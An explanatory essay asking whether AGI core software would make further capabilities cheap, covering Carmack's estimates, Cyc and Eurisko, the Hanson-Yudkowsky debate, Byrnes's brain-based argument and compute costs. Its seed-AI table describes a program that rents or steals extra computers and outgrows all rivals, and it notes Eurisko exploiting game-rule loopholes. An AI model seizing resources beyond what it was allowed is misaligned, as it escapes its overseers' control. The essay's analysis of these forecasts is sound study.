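# Would the core software for artificial general intelligence be enough to build everything else cheaply?

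## The claim: write the core program and the rest comes cheaply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. In 2022 John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Carmack* that the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. He bet that fewer than six key insights were still missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. The AGI he had in mind was a "universal remote worker", software that does anything a person now does through a computer, but not physical work.

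The guess reflects a broader claim that once somebody has written a general-purpose learning program, every further capability will follow quickly and at modest cost. A number of programmers and AI theorists hold some version of this claim.

Carmack gave his reasons in a 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *Exclusive Q&A*. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and by his estimate the part that specifies the brain takes about 40 megabytes. He also cited existing AI systems. The core logic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was thousands of lines long, although it relied on a large framework of supporting software. The Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes would hold a million lines of code, so his much lower figure of tens of thousands also depends on his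 remark that the genome is not tightly coded and on the example of existing AI programs.

He never claimed that the code alone would be enough, and he expected the missing insights to work together with data and GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, "at scale". A human-level system might need thousands of GPUs and cost $1,000 an hour at first, and he expected a couple of decades of better hardware to bring that down to $1. Once a system could learn as a toddler does, "an army of engineers", cognitive scientists and education specialists would start teaching it. He also rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming almost at once, but he expected people to eventually stop building a custom system for each task.

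### Program, model and system

People use "AI" to mean at least three things that differ greatly in cost. The core program is the code that defines how a system learns and acts, before it has learned anything. A trained model is that code together with the numbers produced by training. A deployed system is a trained model inside a product or process that people rely on, along with its hardware, testing, permissions and support.

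The core program for a phone's dictation feature might be a few thousand lines long, and when first written it turns speech into gibberish. Training it on many thousands of hours of recorded speech produces a trained model that can transcribe a clear voice in a quiet room. To turn that model into a deployed system, the phone's maker still has to fit it onto a small chip, make it work in wind and with regional accents, decide what happens to the recordings, and answer customers whose messages came out wrong.

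Training turns the program into the model. The program contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The computer takes an example, compares the program's output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples, for millions or billions of rounds. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and sometimes receives a reward, rather than being given the right answer, and the behaviour that led to the reward becomes more likely. Carmack compared parameters to the connections between brain cells. A brain has up to 100 trillion connections, and he put GPT-3 at about 160 billion parameters, a gap of 500 times or more, though he thought the comparison greatly overstated how much an AI would need.

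Compute is the processing power that all this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model that uses each of a billion parameters once for every word it reads performs at least a billion multiplications per word, so reading a trillion words takes at least 10²¹ FLOP. Adjusting the parameters adds more. Ten lines of code can run a trillion times, so we can't estimate the electricity bill from the length of the program.

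### Two routes from the core to everything else

A working core program could gain other capabilities in several ways, one of which is to learn them directly. It would pick up bookkeeping, then Portuguese, then circuit design, through study and practice, as a person would. Nobody would have to write new code for each skill, so adding one would cost only as much as the lessons. Carmack's picture of AGI fits this route. Customers would order artificial workers from a cloud service, as they now order computing power, and assign them to whatever jobs they had.

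The other way is automated research, in which the program does the work of scientists and engineers and builds specialised systems that have the skills. It could design a better driving system without being good at driving itself. If it works on improving AI, each improvement may help it make the next. This idea appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" and in the more recent notion of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

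Direct learning removes the need for a development project, while automated research keeps the project but replaces its staff, so somebody still has to pay for the experiments, prototypes and failed attempts. The saving from automated research is large if wages made up most of the project's cost, but it may be small if most of the money went on test runs and equipment.

The older, more conventional view is that every application needs its own development work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this view with two alternatives, using industrial design as his example. In his account, economists expect people to do a lot of research and development before AI fits into a design workflow, while many AI researchers expect AI systems to do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it, because a copy of the AGI that wants to do industrial design can figure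 it out.

### Four counterarguments

Critics of the claim make four main objections. First, a short program may need enormous numbers of chips to train it, run it and try out improvements. Second, a general learner needs data, and for many skills the records are scarce, private or absent. Third, getting a method that works in principle to work at full size takes a long series of engineering adjustments. Fourth, deploying a working core requires testing, permissions, integration and support, which can cost more than the core itself.

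Carmack's statement already accounts for chips and data. He assumed that everyone has access to data and that the cost of chips falls over time. He and his critics therefore disagree about how much chips and data cost and how often that cost recurs.

### What "cheaply" could mean

"Cheaply" can mean that the total cost is low, or that each new skill adds little cost, even if the initial work was extremely expensive. People arguing about AGI easily switch between these meanings. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much they differ.

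Suppose a core program costs $10 million to write and $5 billion to train, and each skill afterwards costs $1 million in lessons and checking. A rival who develops a separate system for every skill pays $50 million for each one. But $40 million of that goes on testing, permissions and customer support, as the last column of the table shows, and the general program does not reduce those costs.

| Number of skills | Separate systems | General program, $1 million per skill | General program, $41 million per skill |
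|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $5,011 million | $5,051 million |
| 100 | $5,000 million | $5,110 million | $9,110 million |
| 1,000 | $50,000 million | $6,010 million | $46,010 million |

At $1 million per skill, the extra cost is a fiftieth of that of separate development, so the program is cheap in the second sense but not in the first. Its owner spends more than $5 billion before the first skill is ready, about one five-hundredth of it on writing the core, and separate development remains cheaper for up to 102 skills. When deployment costs are included, the same program saves only $9 million per skill and needs 557 skills to come out ahead.

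Running costs are extra. At Carmack's opening price of $1,000 an hour, an artificial worker on a 2,000-hour year would cost $2 million annually, more than employing most of the people it might replace. At $1 an hour, it would cost $2,000. So he forecasts a low extra cost, but only after an expensive start and a long fall in hardware prices. Byrnes expects the total cost to be low too, with training that fits on something like a single gaming GPU.

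### Keen Technologies

Carmack has since tried to find the missing insights himself. His company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022, and he told Dallas Innovates that he wanted to work out the "six important things" before wasting $100 million of someone's money on a warehouse of GPUs. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) announced that Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, had partnered with him, aiming to build a genuine AI prototype by 2030.

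By 2025 Keen had six researchers and no product. In the slides for a talk that year, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, Carmack listed among his missteps starting at too low a level and putting off larger experiments for too long. He also described problems with learning a second skill. With Gato, a DeepMind model that plays many games with one set of parameters, he noted that learning a game from scratch worked better than adapting the model that already knew others, even though a program with years of game time ought to begin a new game better than a novice. Learning games one after another was also much harder than learning them side by side. These brief remarks about video games and one model from 2022 are too little evidence to settle anything, but if the problems held generally, learning each new skill directly would no longer take little extra work.

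Carmack reversed one of his earlier opinions with the company's most visible project. In 2022 he had said he would almost write off anyone who made a physical body the cornerstone of their approach to AGI. Three years later he gave a talk showing a robot that played Atari games with a camera and a real joystick. According to Amii's summary, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers had grown too comfortable with simulations that wait for the program to act.

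*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Carmack and Sutton, 2026) describes the finished machine, which costs under $1,000 to build. Much of the work went into keeping it running. Plastic gears in the motors wore out, so the team bought motors with metal ones. A plastic coupling also broke. The robot's jerky movements then wore out the joystick. Smoother settings fixed this but could make the current spike until a motor needed a manual restart, so the team wrote a reflex that briefly cuts the motor's force. After that, the program learned six games over about 145 hours of experiments without anyone stepping in.

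When the team moved what the program had learned to a second robot of identical build, it did worse on all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but narrowly missed the ball. Slight physical differences between the robots were enough to cause the drop. This small example of the deployment gap offers some evidence for both sides, because in the two games where the researchers let the program keep learning on the new robot, its play improved without a redesign.

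### Do language models already contain the core?

Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to The Decoder's report *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Their departure touches on a broader dispute about whether the core program already exists. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn by predicting what comes next in huge quantities of text, and which developers then train further for particular uses. Some people therefore think the core program has existed for years.

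OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). When Richard Sutton announced Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

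The two men are partly judging different things. Brockman was talking about a trained model, after all the money had been spent on it, and Sutton was talking about the method such models use to learn. A wasteful core program could still produce a very capable model if its owner spent enough on training. The software around a model matters too. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a special software layer, and 62.7% with the test's neutral one. The label "AGI" doesn't help much either, because its meaning has shifted, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

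The costs are easier to pin down than the label. In at least nine cases, a general design, program or model already existed and somebody tried to get more out of it. These cases range from hand-built knowledge bases and the human brain to driverless taxis. For each one, we can ask what the core was and what it cost, what else people needed before it was useful and what that cost, and how much of it all carried over to the next task.

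## Cyc, Eurisko and the dispute over architecture and knowledge

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent the 1970s writing programs that he hoped would make discoveries by themselves. When they stalled, he spent almost forty years giving another program the everyday knowledge he thought they had lacked. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson later drew opposite lessons from his work. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's architecture, the design of the program that learns and reasons, mattered most. Hanson put more weight on knowledge, the many particular things a system has stored or learned.

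### Eurisko

Lenat's first program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), was his 1976 doctoral project. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. One heuristic was to try a looser version of any test that almost never came out true. For example, two sets picked at random are almost never equal, so the program would loosen "equal" to "the same length", which is close to the idea of a number. AM reportedly got as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. However, Lenat had to pick these finds out from the trivial ones, and he named them himself.

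AM then stopped making interesting discoveries and went back to elementary arithmetic. Each one it had made drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so AM made roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics. Lenat could restart its progress by adding heuristics by hand, but the effect never lasted long.

His answer was Eurisko, a program that could also discover new heuristics. The obituary notice *Douglas B. Lenat* dates it to the late 1970s at Stanford. Discovering heuristics was harder than discovering mathematics. AM stored each mathematical idea as a short piece of code in the language Lisp, and a small change to that code often gives another sensible idea, but a small change to the code of a heuristic nearly always gives nonsense. Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko. In his later notation, a heuristic looked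 like a form with labelled entries for the conditions of its use, the actions to take, its good and bad results so far, and a number for its worth. One heuristic could then make another broader or narrower by editing its entries.

Eurisko became famous for a game in which players design a fleet of warships on a trillion-dollar budget. Its fleets exploited loopholes in the rules and won the tournament twice in a row. Lenat withdrew it after the organisers threatened to stop holding the event. He never published the source code, so other researchers could not repeat the work or check how much of the success was due to Lenat himself.

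In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky says that Eurisko improved some of its heuristics for changing heuristics, and that the improved ones made a few more changes before progress stopped. He thought the program was far less capable than its programmer and quickly used up the few improvements it could make.

### Cyc

Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge. He told WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that around 1983 he noticed almost every branch of AI hitting "the same brick wall" because programs had no common sense. A person learns quickly because each new fact connects to thousands of old ones, but his programs had almost no old facts to connect new ones to. He decided to write down common sense by hand until a program had enough knowledge to read and ask questions, after which it could learn the rest by itself.

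Cyc began in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later moved to Lenat's company, Cycorp. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes the project's method. Staff read ordinary sentences and looked for knowledge that the writer had taken for granted. If a sentence describes a horse going into a barn while "its head" is wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is replaced with "roof", they know that it refers to the barn. Staff would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalize the first statement as far as possible ("animals have heads"), and translate it into formal logic.

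Good generalisations saved Cyc's staff a lot of work. They would have needed on the order of a hundred million statements to say that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups share no members unless one falls under the other.

Even so, the work was slow. Lenat and Marcus say a team of about 50 took four decades, or 2,000 person-years, to write tens of millions of statements by hand. More money would not have sped this up much, because larger teams generally got less done in total as the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. That is $100,000 per person-year and nearly $7 per rule, including the cost of the software.

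The software was expected to be the easy part of Cyc, because logic already provided a general method, called theorem proving, for drawing conclusions from Cyc's statements. To find out whether a father watching his daughter's first step is smiling, the program starts with the assumption that he isn't and combines it with rules such as "people love their children" until it reaches a contradiction. This takes about half a dozen steps with six well-chosen rules, but with tens of millions of rules there are far too many combinations to try.

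So Cycorp wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One handles chains of location (Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States), another solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the company noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Lenat's team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

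Cycorp did a development project for every task, which bears directly on the cost of adding capabilities. Cyc's general core could in principle derive anything that followed from what it knew, but in practice it contributed nothing. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often turned the answer into another reasoner. New customers also needed new knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cycorp interviewed a client's specialists and went through its documents before each application. This work could lead to clever inferences. For example, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other.

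Nobody outside the company knows exactly how well Cyc worked. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that no one had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Lenat and Marcus describe it from the inside, and Lenat had an interest in defending his company. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent, and it never reached the stage at which it would learn the rest by reading. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) says that developers who need common sense in a practical system still build it separately for each project rather than sharing it.

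### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and thought Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. He and Hanson argued about this on their shared blog in 2008, as part of a longer dispute over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everything else, which Yudkowsky called going "FOOM".

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first such machine the last invention people needed to make.

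Yudkowsky's version begins with a seed AI, a program just capable enough to improve itself. He expected the decisive growth to take weeks or hours. Each step in his scenario depends on a separate assumption.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| A small team writes the seed AI | Only a few deep insights are missing |
| The program runs on modest hardware | Better algorithms can make up for less computing power |
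| It rewrites its own algorithms, and the better version finds more improvements | Each improvement leads to at least as much further improvement |
| It rents or steals many more computers | Extra hardware makes it much more capable |
| It outgrows all its rivals together | Rivals cannot copy its gains in time |

In 2011 he suggested that artificial general intelligence would take about ten insights, not far from Carmack's later guess of fewer than six. He also suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, because he thought evolution had designed the brain rather badly. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

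The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Yudkowsky explains in his book with Hanson by using the example of a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the owner has received $300 after thirty years. If the bond cost $100 and the owner reinvests every payment at the same rate, the gain over the same period is about $1,645. Growth is steady in the first case (y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t is time), while in the second it depends on how much has already built up (dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth). Yudkowsky argued that people have reinvested their discoveries in better tools and methods but never in better brains, whereas an AI could do both.

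Compounding alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. The first reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

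He sets out three possibilities for AI: an "intelligence fizzle", an "intelligence combustion" and the explosion. In a fizzle, the returns on thinking shrink so fast that reinvestment hardly matters. For example, if the improvement equals the natural logarithm of the work put in, a thousand units of work yield 6.908 units. Putting those back in raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In a combustion, AI speeds up the economy gradually, with no single system far ahead, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson.

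He favoured the explosion largely because of human evolution. Our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the later stages of their evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He inferred that better minds need not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. But the way natural selection worked on brains is little evidence of how fast a program would run out of improvements to its own code. Eurisko, the nearest thing to a real example, ran out. Yudkowsky expected this of any weak system, and he assumed that human programmers would have to push a seed AI past that point. Nobody knew how far away the point was or how much it would cost to reach.

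### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought Lenat had learned the right lesson. He argued that if the creator of the AI system Yudkowsky most admired had concluded that architecture was overrated, people should take that conclusion seriously. Hanson called Cyc's knowledge base spectacular in size and scope, and said he would expect serious AI projects to import it.

Yudkowsky replied by proposing a test in which every English name in a program is replaced with a random label, to see what the program can still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well, because its skill doesn't depend on the names of the pieces. He thought Cyc would retain at most a little mathematics, because "horse" and "barn" were only words in the program. He would not fear Cyc even with a million programmers working on it and a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation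 either if someone swapped every word they heard or spoke for a random label.

Hanson based his wider case on the history of technology. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team built the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, explicitly aiming to use better tools to make better tools. The team had most of the key ideas years before anyone else, but it never became dramatically more productive, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

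*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen objections to the small-team scenario. He says that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems worked. Progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, since programmers often had to wait until computers were cheap enough for an idea to be practical. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where having many workable details matters more than the overall plan. He also says that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing what they had learned, which needed no great change in the brain. Hanson asserts all this in a single paragraph. A reader complained that the works he cites give much weaker support than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser, who had posted the passage approvingly, agreed.

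Hanson also asked why one project should improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. Everyone else would be working on the same problem, with far more people and money, and would be selling each other the results. A team that kept its discoveries secret would lose the income from selling them and the benefit of other people's work.

Hanson took the argument about detail furthest in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said that most of the value in tools lies in fairly specific ones, and that he expected intelligence to be the same, a large collection of tools that are each useful for some things. According to the interview's summary, he thinks researchers could not reproduce everything an insect does even if they tried, although they have enough computing power. In his view, much of the insect's intelligence lies in doing many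 small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and not only in the core functions that researchers might say they can already reproduce. This is a judgement, and he cites no experiment for it. Carmack's Atari program had trouble on a second robot of the same build, which fits Hanson's view.

### How the predictions fared

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models acquired a wide range of everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without their developers needing to import Cyc's rules. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have collected too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still argued that a trustworthy AI would need something like Cyc alongside a language model, because Cyc can show each step of its reasoning. They cited, among other evidence, a ChatGPT answer that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Such mistakes by an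 early chatbot support their point about reliability, but they don't make writing rules by hand a practical alternative.

Yudkowsky did not foresee the method that won, however. In 2008 he was dismissive of large neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs that language models are built from. Those networks learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, much the sort of accumulated content whose importance Hanson had stressed. Each man was partly right, because a general program could absorb the knowledge without anyone translating it into logic, but the knowledge had to exist first. That also explains much of the difference in cost. Cycorp paid nearly $7 for each rule, while the developers of language models could start from text that other people had already written. Someone would still have to produce training material for a skill that nobody has written down.

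Yudkowsky's estimate of the hardware has proved less accurate. The revival of neural networks is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Its ideas were mostly old, but it ran on GPUs, which made it possible to train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, and most of the advances depended on that growth.

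One defence of Yudkowsky is that he was talking about running a mind rather than training one, and small language models do run on a laptop. But these are much weaker than the large ones, they stop learning once training ends, and somebody has already paid for the training. Another defence is a thought experiment. Suppose someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without today's chips. Researchers might have got surprisingly far, perhaps further than with the chips alone. Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of compute to the limits of the researchers rather than to any law of computer science. That may be true, and no experiment so far rules it out, but it doesn't make AI any cheaper for actual researchers. Yudkowsky has since called for international limits on large GPU clusters.

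It is harder to judge whether progress came from a few insights or many. Most language models use the transformer, a network design whose central idea is simple, and much of the improvement from one generation to the next came from making it bigger. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to hundreds of small improvements. The answer depends on whether such engineering improvements count as insights, and neither man had said in advance whether they would.

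Hanson's picture of intelligence as a collection of separate tools fits poorly with one network that can translate, write code and answer questions about history. Yudkowsky has since said that he predicted this kind of breadth. He did argue in the debate that an AI good enough to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but he didn't clearly predict that a simple design would produce such an AI. The two men disagreed again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples. In the 2019 interview, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He also said that the AI boom then under way looked much like earlier ones, a comparison that now looks wrong.

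Hanson better predicted whether gains would stay with the team that made them. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to remain so different that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had with cars and computers, and they did. An improvement to the transformer now helps with speech, images and text, in any company that learns of it. What a model has learned is harder to pass on. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters if both started from the same partly trained model, but this generally fails for two that companies trained separately. The usual way to transfer knowledge between those is to train one model on the other's output, which takes more computing power.

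## The human brain: one design that learns many skills

Eurisko and Cyc did not become general learners, but people are general learners. They are born with much the same brain, yet one becomes a plumber, another becomes a tax lawyer, and a third changes trade at forty. A machine that worked the same way would not need a separate development project for each trade. Steven Byrnes argues for this in *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025 and amended in July 2026. Byrnes trained as a physicist and works on the safety of AI that uses the brain's methods of learning.

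### The argument

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a system that can work out for itself what it doesn't yet know. His example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and takes it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A reader complained that this would disqualify almost every human. Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example of something current AI plainly could not do, not as a definition. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

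Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts with random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells. For readers who doubt this, he makes the same argument about the whole brain, whose design has to fit in the genome. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans used this one design, without modification, to develop farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and AI researchers have yet to find.

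Byrnes concludes that a single AGI design could learn any trade, including industrial design. His other example is a new kind of remotely operated robot. An ordinary person can take the controls and improve rapidly within a few hours, so nobody has to breed a new subspecies of human to operate it. He therefore expects that an AGI would already be a good robotics program, and that nobody would have to develop one separately. Someone would still have to develop the robot's body, but he thinks this would take little work because such robots are already capable and inexpensive.

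### Byrnes's estimates

Byrnes guesses that the single gaming GPU that could train an AGI could also run it at human speed. Once this kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over 0 to 2 calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would reach both clear relevance to AGI and superintelligence within about a week. He thinks this kind of AI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

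Byrnes starts counting person-years only once an AI is clearly relevant, meaning that it does useful intellectual work that language models can't do, opens up large new commercial opportunities, or otherwise looks intelligent. He says that getting that far takes a lot of work, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to discover how the cortex learns. Thirty person-years at $1 million each would cost $30 million, but that would pay only for the work done after an AI becomes clearly relevant.

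He expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like system could not acquire human-level ability by imitating text. It would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games, so any serious obstacle would have stopped it before it could do useful work. After that, its developers could add more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the missing tricks.

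Byrnes contrasts his figure with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He reads it as putting millions of person-years of research into the same gap. The scenario fits that research into a short time by having AI do it. By March 2027, its fictional company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, or 1.5 million person-years of coding a year. Both forecasts end in a sudden jump, but Byrnes expects it to require almost no research.

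His July 2026 addition links to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). There he argues that language models' efficiency gains over the years are smaller than people think and owe much to the models' reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like system would largely avoid this reliance.

### How much fits in the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Carmack arrived at 40 megabytes by counting only the part that concerns the brain.

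A list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times the capacity of the genome. DNA cannot specify the connections one by one, so it has to provide rules for growing them and for adjusting them through experience.

That is good evidence for a compact design, but it doesn't show that the brain learns nearly everything. A short rule applied repeatedly can also build a lot of inborn structure. A 775-megabyte program also isn't small. At 40 characters a line, it would have about 19 million lines of code, nearly as many as the Chrome browser.

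One reader suggested that evolution had probably packed the information densely, so people shouldn't picture a short, elegant script. The reader also suggested that machinery in the cell and the womb might hold parts of the design. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too, and that AI developers could leave out much of what the brain contains, such as instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. He thinks the uniformity of the cortex is stronger evidence than the size of the genome.

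Even a very short program can be hard to find. Byrnes makes this point in answering the objection that somebody would already have discovered such a powerful method. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a $1 million prize, yet the proof may turn out to be simple. This is a fair answer, but it also means that the core program's length is very weak evidence of the cost of discovering it.

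### How uniform is the cortex?

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views in a decades-old debate about how the brain gets its skills. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby saw the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a particular problem, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. The opposing view goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found much the same structure throughout the cortex. On this view, the genome provides a learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience.

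In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed edge-detecting cells like those in the visual cortex. The ferrets could see with it, though less well than with a normal visual cortex, possibly because of the surgery itself. Similar evidence comes from blind people who have taught themselves to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

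However, each job is done in the same place in almost everyone's brain, which suggests a good deal of inborn organisation. The areas also differ in structure. The main visual area has much more densely packed neurons than most others, and the motor cortex barely has one of the standard layers. In a 2014 article in *Science*, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex probably relies on a varied set of basic operations, combined differently from place to place, rather than one circuit repeated everywhere.

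Other parts of the brain learn in their own ways. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone. This learning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Learning to fear a signal depends on the amygdala. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of another such region, the basal ganglia, suspected that the cortex does roughly what language models already do and that AI lacks what these other regions do. If so, AGI would be a language model with some additions. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the important part. He told another reader that AI researchers already know the methods the other regions use, and apply them where they help.

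Byrnes's conclusion could hold even if the cortex uses twenty different methods, because one brain contains all twenty and can still learn plumbing or tax law. But researchers would then have twenty methods to discover, which would make the figure of 30 person-years harder to believe.

### The compute in a lifetime

To estimate how much compute a person uses in growing up, we need to know how much arithmetic the brain does each second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares several ways to estimate this. One counts the signals that pass through the brain's connections and allows some arithmetic for each, which gives a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another starts with the retina, whose work computers can partly reproduce, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith thought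 it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a billion seconds of life (about 32 years) takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra used the same kind of calculation in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. In 2025, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used a lower figure, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and said that this much compute cost roughly $200,000. The table applies that price to Carlsmith's figures.

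| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in a billion seconds | Cost at the 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $6,700 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $670,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $67 million |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $670 billion |

The commenter expected the price to fall nearly sevenfold in five years. If it has, the central estimate of the compute in one human lifetime costs about $400,000 in late 2026. OpenAI used twenty times as much compute, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train GPT-4, so a large AI company could easily afford a human lifetime of compute unless the brain's computation is near the top of the estimated range.

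Byrnes expects AGI to need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $13,000. Spread over a billion seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes says training might take many months on one gaming GPU, but that researchers would more likely use ten or so H100s, a common data-centre chip, and finish in a couple of weeks. This roughly agrees with his compute figure, because ten H100s at full speed would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in 23 days. If the brain's true speed is near the middle of Carlsmith's range, training would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same ten chips would need more than three years.

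Memory may be a tighter limit. Another reader pointed out that a top gaming GPU holds 32 gigabytes, far short of the 100 terabytes needed for the brain's connections. Even a hundredth as many connections, at 2 bits each, would take 250 gigabytes.

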